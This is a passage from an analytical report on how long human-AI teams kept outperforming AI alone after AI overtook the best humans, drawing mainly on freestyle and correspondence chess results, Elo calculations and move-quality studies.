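# How long humans keep a useful role beside strong AI: chess, Go, protein structure prediction and other automated fields

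## What a complementarity period is and how to measure its length

A complementarity period is the time during which AI working alone beats the best unaided human at a task, but a human and an AI working together still beat the AI. Its length measures how long adding a human still helps once AI is better than the best human. Chess is the best-known case. Strong players who consulted computers kept beating computers for some years after the machines had overtaken the world champions. Go, protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis have each gone through at least part of the same sequence.

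*Cyborg Periods*, an essay on AI strategy, describes a closely related idea. It divides the history of a field into a human period, a "cyborg period" in which human–AI teams outperform both people and machines, and an AI period in which the human contribution is "negligible to negative". It says the middle stage may be very brief in some fields and that others may skip it. Forecasters of AI progress care about the length of this stage because AI may overtake people in AI research itself. The longer people stay useful there after AI becomes strong at the work, the longer progress may keep to a human pace.

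### Human, machine and team

Let H be the performance of the best human working without AI, A the performance of the best AI working alone, and T the performance of the best human-AI team. Complementarity holds when T is greater than both H and A. Performance can mean accuracy, tournament points or the speed of producing good results. If the measure is an error, T must instead be lower than both H and A.

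Researchers use this test under several names. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experimental paper on AI explanations, asked whether teams reach "complementary team performance", and Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat "synergy" and "complementarity" as the same thing. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a standard version with a yes-or-no answer. For dating a period it helps to know the size of the gain as well, since a gain that shrinks from year to year gives some warning of the end. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) measures it by subtracting the better of H and A from T. In its stock-ordering experiment the teams scored 0.5338 against 0.4842 for the better of the two alternatives, a gain of about 10%. (The people in its "human-only"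 condition had a conventional optimisation program to advise them, so that H is not an unaided human in the strict sense. Such details are common, and they matter.)

An improvement on the human alone is easily mistaken for complementarity, which requires the team to beat the AI alone as well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the first result "augmentation" and the second "synergy". In one task in an experiment it discusses, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The AI helped the people, but it was more accurate without them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same distinction to scientific research and warns that having different strengths does not by itself make a team better than its members.

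On a bird-identification task in the same experiment, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is complementarity, but it would fall outside a complementarity period because people still outperformed the AI.

A team can do worse than its AI, even though the human could score exactly A by accepting every AI answer. Campagner and colleagues work out when a team does better. If the team always keeps answers on which human and AI agree, T and A can differ only in cases where the human overrides the AI. An override adds one right answer if it corrects an error and loses one if the AI was correct. So when A is above H, T exceeds A only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the human overrides it.

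In a study of knee scans that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, radiologists gave their own diagnosis, saw the output of a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. They kept their own diagnosis against the AI's 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238. They were 77% accurate with the AI, compared with 76% without it and 80% for the AI alone. To improve on the AI alone, people have to be right more often than wrong when they overrule it, and this gets harder as AI improves. If an AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, the human has to correct the one error without changing any of the 99 correct answers.

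### The three dates

Three dates divide a field's history. The start date is when AI assistance first makes the best humans better than they are unaided. The overtaking date is when the best AI alone first reliably beats the best unaided humans. The end date is when the best human–AI team no longer does measurably better than the best AI alone.

The word "reliably" is there because a single victory proves little. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by one point over six games, but six games are too few to show which of two nearly equal opponents is stronger.

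An invented field, with scores out of 100 on a fixed test, shows how the dates work.

| Year | Best human (H) | AI alone (A) | Best team (T) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 70 | 40 | 70 | AI gives no help yet |
| 2000 | 70 | 55 | 73 | Start date |
| 2008 | 71 | 74 | 80 | Overtaking date |
| 2012 | 71 | 84 | 87 | The team's lead shrinks |
| 2015 | 71 | 90 | 90 | End date |

The human and the machine were the best combination for fifteen years counted from the start date, or seven counted from the overtaking date. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. The longer one measures how long teamwork was the best way to do the job, and it meets the formal test for complementarity because T is above both H and A from 2000 onwards. The shorter one leaves out the years when the human was useful simply because the machine was worse, so it covers only the time when a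 person added something to a machine that no longer needed help to win. In this report, "complementarity period" always means the shorter span. The start date is still worth recording because some fields have a clear start and a disputed overtaking date.

The gap between the counts can be large. If the overtaking date in the table were 2013 and the other dates stayed the same, the long count would still be fifteen years, but the complementarity period would fall to two. A forecaster who took the fifteen-year figure from such a field and applied it to AI research, counting from the day AI overtook researchers, would greatly overestimate how long researchers would remain useful.

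Both spans also differ from the time machines take to improve from beginner to champion level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by AI Impacts, estimates this at around 49 years for chess.

### The Elo scale

In games, H, A and T come from results against opponents, and the usual way to express them is the Elo rating, named after the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula, which for a player with a lead of D points comes to:

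expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a lead of 100 rating points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64%. Over a hundred games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses; the formula does not distinguish between them. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of about 91%, or odds of ten to one, and a lead of zero gives 50%.

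The predictions are decent but not exact. Berg checked them in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, using about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between chess programs. Among people, the weaker player did slightly better than the formula predicts when the rating gap was wide, while among programs the weaker side did slightly worse.

A more serious limit is that rating differences are meaningful only among players who have met each other or common opponents. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations. A rating of 3,500 earned against other engines does not show that an engine is 650 points better than a grandmaster who earned 2,850 against people. The same limit applies to a centaur, the chess term for a human or a team of humans who plays with engine help and makes the final choice of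 move. Finding out whether centaurs are stronger than engines requires games between them.

### Why end dates are hard to fix

Few contests have directly compared teams with AI alone, and they tend to stop once the outcome starts to look obvious, just when the data would be most useful. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the essayist Gwern complained that centaur tournaments had ceased "a while ago" and supposed that the centaur era would have looked shorter had they continued. He may be right, but missing contests could equally hide a human advantage that lasted longer than anyone noticed. The record usually supports a range for when the period ended, from the last good evidence that T was above A to the first good evidence that it was not.

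The same gap affects estimates of when AI overtakes humans. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that claims of AI "parity" with its Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, rest on a July 2024 snapshot of individuals who worked largely alone. In live practice, they discuss their forecasts and update them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection to the method is fair.

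Even where contests exist, they may be too short to detect the team's lead, which is small by definition near the end of a period. A lead of 20 Elo points gives an expected score of just under 53%, and if half the games are draws, it takes roughly 600 games to distinguish that from an even match. Few tournaments with human participants come near that number. Results also depend on the team's skill. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many experiments give people no chance to learn how to work with the AI, and so hinder the effect they set out to find. A low T measured with newcomers to a tool is therefore weak evidence about the best team.

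Differences in hardware and thinking time can also make the human's contribution hard to measure. Suppose a human and an engine, with a fast computer and three days per move, beat the same engine playing alone on a laptop with three minutes per move. The win could come from the human, the computer or the extra time. A clean test would give both sides the same engine, machine and time, so that the human is the only difference. A second test would compare the human's contribution with the strength gained by spending the same money on more computing power. A human who improves play on equal hardware may still add less than that extra computing power would, so the two tests can give end dates that are years apart.

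The measured length also depends on what "AI alone" includes. Part of a centaur player's skill was knowing which of several engines to trust in a given position. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) describes a system, built out from DeepMind's AlphaZero, that combines up to ten decision-making programs and played better than AlphaZero by itself. A human who chooses well among engines can improve on a single engine, but may add nothing to a program that also does the choosing.

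Ceiling effects also make the length hard to measure, because a test that is nearly solved can no longer show which competitor is better. In chess, this happens because stronger players draw more often. Milvang found that the share of drawn games rose from 22% to 40% as the average rating of the players went from 1,800 to 2,400. Berg found that engines of equal rating drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with the highest shares among the strongest. At 84%, a side that won all the remaining games would score only 58%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 56 points. At 98%, the largest possible lead is 7 points. A human contribution might therefore persist for years or vanish, and the scores would look much the same. An end date from such a field shows when the advantage stopped being visible on that test, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could still help on a harder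 one.

### Improvement, not permission

People often keep their role after they have stopped improving the result. A law may require a doctor's signature, patients may want a person to talk to, and audiences pay to watch humans play chess although a phone plays it better. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible measure wherever legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, because the choice is then between a human with AI and a human without it. Those reasons may be good, but they can't be used to measure how long T stays above A, and the lengths compared here cover only the years in which the human made the result better.

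The line is not always clear. Someone who monitors a machine for safety may look idle for months and then stop one disastrous error. That person has raised T and should be counted if the measure weights errors by the harm they cause, but will probably appear to add nothing if it is average accuracy over a few hundred ordinary cases.

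## Freestyle chess, 1998 to 2017

In freestyle chess, players may consult anything during the game, including engines, databases of past games and other people. They may also let an engine play on its own. From 2005, centaurs (humans playing with engines) and engines alone competed in the same tournaments, with games lasting from about 50 minutes to two hours per player. The results give some idea of how long humans continued to improve engines' play at that pace. The number of years depends first on when engines overtook people, for which there are two reasonable dates, nine years apart.

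### When engines overtook the champions

Chessprogramming Wiki's *Tournaments and Matches* lists the scores of matches between leading players and machines. These are the ones that bear on the date:

| Year | Human | Machine | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
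| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The case for 1997 as the year machines overtook humans is that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in a match. But it won by only one point, and IBM then retired it, so nobody could find out whether it would win again. The programs that took its place drew all three of their matches with Kasparov and Kramnik in 2002 and 2003, so an observer at the end of 2003 would have called the contest even.

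Computers won the next two matches by wide margins. Hydra, a purpose-built machine financed from Abu Dhabi, beat Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5.5 points to 0.5. In December 2006 Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, by two points. From 2007 the list consists almost entirely of handicap matches, in which the grandmaster starts with extra material or some other help. Kasparov dated the change a little earlier, writing that matches between humans and machines held little interest before 1994 or after 2004 (quoted in Juul, 2010, *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*).

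The overtaking date is when machines began to beat the best humans reliably, which favours 2006. Using the first match in which a machine beat the best human would move that date to 1997 and, with the same end date, make the complementarity period nine years longer.

### From León to the open tournaments

Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing that players use computers openly. In June 1998, he played six games against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer with the Fritz 5 engine and a large database. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010).

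The computers seem to have removed most of the difference between the two men, presumably because each could now use a machine to catch his tactical mistakes. Since both had help, the match cannot show how much stronger either became. It was the first formal event of its kind, which makes it a convenient start date, but strong players may well have gained from engines in private before then. León held further events until 2002, again between grandmasters with equal computers, so these also did not test whether a centaur could beat an engine.

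The PAL/CSS tournaments, eight online events held between 2005 and 2008, made that comparison possible. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for them, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran them. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team, with any hardware.

In the first freestyle tournament, in June 2005, two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). One played without human intervention and scored 3½ out of 8. The other had human help and scored 4, losing points through its operators' mistakes. Many people using ordinary computers finished ahead of them. Less than two weeks later, Hydra began its match against Adams, the world number seven, and proved far too strong for him.

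The second surprise was that two American amateurs won the $10,000 first prize. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team "ZackS" as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who had US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and beat teams led by grandmasters. Without computers, a player rated 1685 could expect to score about half a point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2600. In Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen listed a master's degree in statistics.

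Kasparov famously concluded from this that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" (quoted in Teeming Multitudes, 2010). He added that the same combination had also beaten strong players who used their machines less well.

This is an accurate description of June 2005, but it relies heavily on one tournament. The amateurs' process also included three computers, not just good habits. Zor_champ, a team running Hydra, won the second tournament in April 2006. Vasik Rajlich, a chess master who had written the engine Rybka and played together with it, came second, and Rybka playing unassisted came third. About 150 entrants from 37 countries took part, according to Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Each player had only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and the organisers planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move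 so that the humans could contribute more.

Other results support Kasparov. ChessBase revealed at the time that Cramton had qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in 2008 under another nickname, so the first win was probably more than luck. One finalist, a Danish mathematician rated 2163, said he had qualified with a single dual-core computer that he considered below average. Running engines well seems to have been a real skill, quite separate from being good at chess.

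The sixth tournament, in June 2007, shows how much the format could matter. A 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but Rajlich won the final. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who reported on these events and later organised others, offers an explanation in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. He writes that centaurs did better in round-robin finals because they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare. In the open stages, they learned whom they were playing at short notice, and the machines did better than in the finals.

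### What the human did

In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four ways a human could improve on an engine. Nickel gave a similar list from an organiser's perspective. Both lists start from the fact that a person can change the routine an engine would otherwise follow in every position.

Preparation was the most visible part of the work. Engines begin a game from an opening book, a file of prepared moves played without calculation, and an engine with a fixed book may repeat a line that has already lost. Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, the runner-up in the Freestyle Battle of 2014, exploited this against Akhtar, an entry that played automatically. According to his account in Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014), Akhtar had just lost a game with the French Defence, an opening in which the pawns often lock together in the centre.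 Alcala steered for the same opening and locked the centre on move three because he thought engines did not understand such positions. Akhtar followed the lost game for fourteen moves before varying, and Alcala won with the same plan. His advantage depended on the engine being predictable, though, and Cowen pointed out that advanced programs could vary their openings to some extent.

A second job for the human was managing the clock. A human could make the engine recapture a piece at once when there was no real choice, saving time for a position that needed more thought. But a centaur also lost part of every turn to operating the equipment. An unattended engine avoided this delay. In 2014 players received 15 extra seconds for each move, so an engine playing instantly from its book would finish the opening with more time than it started with. It could then calculate without interruption during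 the opponent's turns.

Cowen thought comparing engines was the most important of the four. When two engines disagree about a position, it deserves a closer look. A game from round nine in 2014, which Nickel analysed, shows how this could go wrong. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had three and a half minutes for his 34th move. His engines rated a rook move and a queen check about equally, with both leading to a draw. He trusted them, played the rook move and drew. The check would have won, through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later.

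Nickel timed how long various engines took to find it on a four-core computer:

| Engine | Time until it preferred the winning check |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 3 minutes |
| Rybka 4 | 5 minutes |
| Komodo | 7 minutes |
| Deep Fritz 14 | 11 minutes |
| Houdini 4 | 80 minutes, and then only by a hair |

A player who entered the check and the next few natural moves by hand, then let Stockfish work from there, would have seen the sacrifice after about half a minute. A good centaur added this kind of guess about where to look, which let the engine find the answer in the time available. Günes's opponent had noticed the check in Komodo's analysis while he waited, and had understood how strong it was. The game can also support the other side of the argument, since Stockfish alone, given three minutes on this computer, would have found the move that the centaur missed.

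Finally, a person could choose between moves that the engines rated as equal, using general knowledge of which pawn structures and endgames offer winning chances. According to a profile by the company Optum of Anson Williams, the most successful freestyle player of the period, the choice also depended on the opponent and the stage of the match. Williams and his teammates weren't strong chess players themselves. In the same profile, Cowen suggests that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, trusted engines too little to do well at freestyle chess.

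Humans also introduced errors. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, who played in the Freestyle Battle, listed serious accidents in fifteen of its 435 scheduled games. At least seven were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves. Others included a player resigning a tenable position under time pressure, and two were engine bugs. Because centaurs had to enter their moves by hand, they faced a small but steady risk of human error, which mattered more as the advantage they could hope for shrank.

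### Judging the moves

Tournament results depend on hardware, pairings and luck as well as the human's contribution. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, analyzed the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 revision of an earlier study, he used Stockfish 4 to check the games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments. He divided these into 850 performances, each covering at least 100 moves by one entrant. He compared them with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years, 425 from computer championships and 424 from CEGT, a website that runs long matches between engines.

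He used three measures of quality. The first was how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move. The second was the average error, or how much worse Stockfish rated the player's moves than its preferred ones. The third adjusted this error for how one-sided the position was, since players err more when they are well ahead or behind.

Freestyle entrants were far ahead on matching moves. If two groups are equal in size and quality, each should supply about half of the best performances. Freestyle supplied 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, its share was just under half because the CEGT engines easily outperformed the engines from the championships. The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves.

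Regan acknowledged that Stockfish took at most about 20 seconds per move on a single processor thread, far less time than the players had. He argued that shallow analysis could still support comparisons, just as a coarse net can compare the density of fish in two lakes. He also acknowledged a more serious problem with his earlier version, which used Rybka 3 as the judge. Many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3 might have favoured moves that those versions had suggested. This bias is much less likely in the revision, which used Stockfish 4, an engine that did not exist when the games were played.

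His next paper, *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, gives a reason to distrust the large lead on matching moves. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) found that centaurs steered games into more forcing positions, where one move is clearly best and any strong player will find it. They calculated that an imaginary player rated 3050 would choose the judge's first move 65.0% of the time in positions from three freestyle finals and 59.5% of the time in positions from games between engines. A difference of more than five points would therefore appear even if both groups played equally well.

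The same paper corrects for this with a model that estimates how likely a player of a given rating would be to choose each reasonable move in a position. The estimate of strength is the rating that best fits the moves played. Regan and colleagues applied the model to the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth tournaments, to matches among seven leading engines of 2007–2008, and to a top engine tournament of November 2013.

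| Games | Estimated rating | 95% range | Rating on moves 1–60 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 3096 |

The freestyle teams lead the engines of their own time by 121 points. Engines playing each other produced many very long games, and without the moves after the 60th the lead shrinks to 56 points, about two and a half times its standard error. This is the best evidence that centaurs were stronger than engines up to 2008. It doesn't isolate the human contribution, because the teams often had several computers while each CEGT engine ran on one processor core, and because Rybka 3 was again used to evaluate the play. The sixth final also had a place for the 32-processor machine that had won the qualifier on its own, so some of the "freestyle" play may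 not have come from centaurs.

By 2013, engines alone played almost as well as the human-computer teams of 2008. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage had disappeared. These figures are not enough to support that conclusion, because a team in 2013 would have used 2013 engines. Testing whether people still helped required matches between new teams and new engines.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

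InfinityChess, a chess server, held a freestyle tournament from February to April 2014 with a prize fund of $20,000. Thirty entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur (a human working with an engine) or leave the game to an engine. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine mostly played as centaurs, three mostly used engines alone and two always did.

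Nickel, who directed the tournament, published a count after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games between centaurs and engines, the centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. Their score was 24 points for the wins and 29½ for the draws, or 53½ out of 96, which is 0.557 per game. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points.

The spread of the individual results indicates how far chance could account for this. The average of the squared results is (24 × 1 + 59 × ¼) / 96, or 0.404. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.311, leaves a variance of 0.093 and a standard deviation of 0.305. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 96 gives a standard error of 0.031. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.496 to 0.618, just including an equal score of 0.5. In Elo terms, it runs from a deficit of 3 points to a lead of 84.

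The total also hides some uneven conditions, which appear when the games are split by colour and by opponent:

| Centaurs' games | Played | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Against Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
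| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

White has an advantage because it moves first, and the centaurs had White in 12 more games than Black. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to 0.544 and their lead to about 31 points, which puts equal strength more comfortably within the margin of error. Nickel noticed that 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White and concluded that their strength lay mainly in exploiting the opening. That may be true, but the engines also did much better with White, winning nine games with it and four with Black, so much of the pattern comes from the advantage of moving first.

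The even score against Cryptic matters more than the centaurs' overall lead, because the end date depends on how centaurs did against the best AI present. Two participants from Abu Dhabi entered Cryptic, a private engine, on very powerful computers, one of which had two 20-core processors. On that hardware it was the strongest candidate for the best AI. The score comes from thirty games, which leaves a margin of about 65 Elo points either way, and not all the centaurs who played them were among the best. Still, most of the overall lead came from games against freely available or commercial engines, often on less powerful machines, and the centaurs' own hardware could explain part of it.

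Anson Williams and three helpers, playing as the centaur "Intagrand", won the tournament with 20½ points out of 29, and another centaur, Alcala, came second with 19½, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Those standings combine games against engines with games against other centaurs, some of them weak, and Molina remarked that the way to the top was to beat the weaker players repeatedly. The standings can't be used to extend Nickel's count, which at the same rate would have reached nearly 160 games. A preliminary analysis of the tournament's moves by Regan and colleagues was less favourable to the humans. It found that centaurs still made the games more forcing, but it showed no clear gain in overall quality over engines alone.

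Alcala ended his account by claiming that man and machine would still beat the machine "anytime", although this might change. A match in California that August was a limited test of this claim. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (2014) reported that Nakamura, helped by an old version of Rybka on a 2008 laptop, scored half a point from two games against Stockfish on an eight-core desktop. According to the same report, his engine was rated about 200 points below Stockfish. The Elo formula gives a player 200 points weaker 0.48 points from two games, so Nakamura scored about what his engine might have been expected to score without him.

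### When the human stopped helping

By November 2013, Cowen suspected that humans would stop being useful in freestyle chess. He had based part of his book *Average Is Over* on the success of freestyle teams, but contributors to an online forum for Rybka users were now saying that people no longer added anything in games of ninety minutes a side. They still helped at a day per move, the pace of correspondence chess. Cowen took the suggestion seriously but did not treat it as proved. He thought humans were finding it harder to gain an advantage by pruning bad lines, managing time and setting opening traps. Comparing engines might remain useful for longer, but as the engines approached perfection it would be harder to know which to trust. In 2024, he wrote in Marginal Revolution that choosing between engines by hand had made no sense "for years now".

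Kasparov was more confident. In a conversation with Cowen in May 2017, he maintained that a centaur with the right operator could still outperform the strongest machines. His confidence was in the operator and the process, not in unaided human play. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes Kasparov's book of that year, in which he calls the whole period of competition between people and machines "a tiny dot on the historical timeline".

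An engine called Zor won InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge in 2017, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The best centaur, playing as Thomas A. Anderson, came third, so engines took the first two places. Roland del Rio of Germany had used that nickname in 2014, when he shared sixth place, so the centaurs had at least one experienced player. One tournament's ranking is weak evidence because a single lucky game can change the order and the entrants had unequal hardware. The result shows that the best engines had become at least competitive with the best centaurs who entered, but it doesn't rule out a small human advantage under equal conditions.

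The engines in these tournaments also relied on human preparation. The entries that played automatically in 2014 used specially prepared opening books, and Nickel thought that better books would make Cryptic stronger. InfinityChess also held a team event for engines alone in 2015, with €24,000 in prizes. In the discussion below Steamhammer's *Final Report on Infinity Chess Team Cup 2015*, one reader traced a defeat of Houdini 4 to a dubious twelfth move that seemed to come from the book, so human preparation had probably lost the game before the engine began calculating. "Engine alone" in freestyle chess therefore means that nobody intervened during the game. Counting work done beforehand would extend the period in which humans had a useful role.

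With two possible overtaking dates and three possible end dates, the length comes out as follows:

| End date | Counted from 1997 | Counted from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, the last statistically clear lead for centaurs | 11 years | 2 years |
| 2013, informed doubts about games of ninety minutes | 16 years | 7 years |
| 2017, an engine wins and the best centaur is third | 20 years | 11 years |

The top row is a minimum, because the good data stop in 2008 and nothing suggests that the human advantage vanished that year. After the final PAL/CSS tournament, no freestyle event of comparable standing took place until 2014. The centaurs' narrow lead in 2014 is evidence for a later date, though the analysis of their moves is evidence against one. Gwern estimated, in the comment that avturchin reposted, that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade", which fits a count from 2006 to the middle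 of the 2010s. At ordinary playing speeds, then, the complementarity period lasted between about 7 years (2006–2013) and 20 (1997–2017). The lower half of that range is more plausible, because 20 years requires both the earliest overtaking date and the latest end date.

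## Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move

Correspondence chess is played at a distance, once by postcard and now mostly on a web server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship and allows players to use engines and databases. Players can spend days on a move, so a person who has something to add to an engine's analysis has a much better chance to add it than in freestyle chess, where each player had an hour or two for the whole game.

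The leading players use this time. Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia, who won the 28th championship in a final that began in 2013, spent two or three hours a day on analysis and twice as long at weekends (Fischer, 2016, *A 30 month tournament*). Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd, had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. By his own account, he gave them five days or more for every move in one game (Edwards, 2023, *USA’s Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*).

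### Nickel against the machines

Arno Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who later directed the Freestyle Battle, played two matches that bear on whether a human still helped at this pace. In the first, which ran through 2004, he faced six engines at once without knowing which was which. He wanted to find out how far a player could get by just relaying a computer's moves, a role that people in the debate called the "postman". Early in 2005, Nickel reported in *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives") that the engines led 3½–1½ with one game unfinished. A reader's comment on his chessgames.com player page lists two losses, three draws and a win for Nickel, which would make the final score 3½–2½ to the engines.

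Nickel blamed himself for much of this. He had about 25 other games in progress and a full-time job, he chose openings without special preparation, and he took artificial risks to avoid draws. The engines also had human help. Nickel had wanted their operators to use their own chess knowledge to get the best out of the programs, and he counted their work as part of the experiment. The match showed that engines with plenty of time and attentive operators could trouble a strong correspondence player, but it gave little evidence of how engines would do with operators who only passed on their moves.

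Nickel's second match was against Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine from Abu Dhabi. In a review of the program, Günes and Lutz put its rating above 3,000 in 2004, higher than that of any other machine or any human. Lutz had contributed Hydra's opening moves. Nickel, who was free to consult other engines, won the first two games after six months of play and drew a third.

Nickel described Hydra's weakness in a ChessBase interview, *GM Arno Nickel* (2005). He thought that if a machine started with the wrong idea in a quiet position, calculating further would not correct it. Hydra had much longer to calculate in his games than in a tournament, yet its choices in most of the critical positions were no better. He was badly wrong to predict from this that Michael Adams could draw his coming match with a faster version of Hydra and might even win it.

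Nickel's rating in ordinary chess was about 2,100, some 640 points below Adams's. Yet with engines and months to think, Nickel beat Hydra, which then decisively beat Adams, one of the best players in the world, who played unaided. The two results fit complementarity, but they come from only three games against Nickel and six against Adams, at very different speeds. Some of what Hydra lacked may also have come from Nickel's extra engines rather than from Nickel.

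### A move the engines rejected

Edwards describes in more detail what a human could contribute. One of his examples is his win over Evgeny Lobanov, then Russia's correspondence champion, in the 2017 Spanish Masters. Edwards had prepared the decisive idea well before the game began. He played White, and his 12th move was a bishop move that engines and strong players had long rated as a mistake.

The bishop move looked like a mistake because Black seemed able to win a knight. Black's queen attacks, White's knight goes to the edge of the board to chase it, and the queen escapes with check. After an exchange of pieces in the centre, a black pawn advances and attacks the knight, which has no safe square. An engine analysing the bishop move reaches this position, calculates that White will lose a piece, and searches more promising moves instead.

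However, White can reply by capturing a pawn next to the black king with the same bishop, giving check. Black can take the bishop and later the knight, but White's queen and rook then reach the exposed king. In Edwards's favourite line, White's attack becomes unstoppable on move 24, twelve moves after the bishop move that started it.

Edwards describes such an idea as outside an engine's horizon. An engine cannot follow every continuation to the same depth, so it spends less effort on those that look bad early. It may therefore never search far enough to find the justification for a move that first appears to lose. Edwards reported that engines continued to rate the bishop move poorly for days. When he started them from the position after the sacrifice, they confirmed at great depth that White was winning. He knew where to look because he had written a book about this type of sacrifice.

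Lobanov saw the danger two moves later and avoided the main line, but still lost. About a month after that, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position over the board and played a different move.

The bishop move was a successful override. Edwards does not say how often his overrides failed, so the example cannot show that they helped on average. He also attributes his easy win over Lobanov partly to Russian players' lack of powerful computers. The human idea and the better hardware both contributed to the win, and we cannot tell from one game how much each mattered.

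In a shorter article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) argued that this way of winning had largely disappeared. Engines such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish now judge positions with trained neural networks instead of rules written by programmers. Using these engines, he found serious errors in almost all his old games. He thought the main hope left for humans was slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked and nothing can be calculated to a clear result.

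Edwards tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd world final. The engines rated more than a dozen moves as equal, while Edwards followed his own plan to lure one of Black's pawns forward, step by step, until his pieces could break through on the other side of the board. The pawn took its second step on move 71. Forcing the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards changed plans, and the game ended in a draw on move 119. His original plan may have been better than anything the engines suggested, but the draw doesn't show that it was.

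Edwards calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine" and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under stress within a decade. His experience is good evidence of how quickly a new kind of engine can remove a specialist's advantage. It is weaker evidence about doctors and lawyers, because a chess player can do no better than draw against an opponent who makes no serious mistake, and most professions have no such limit on what skill can achieve.

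### How the wins disappeared

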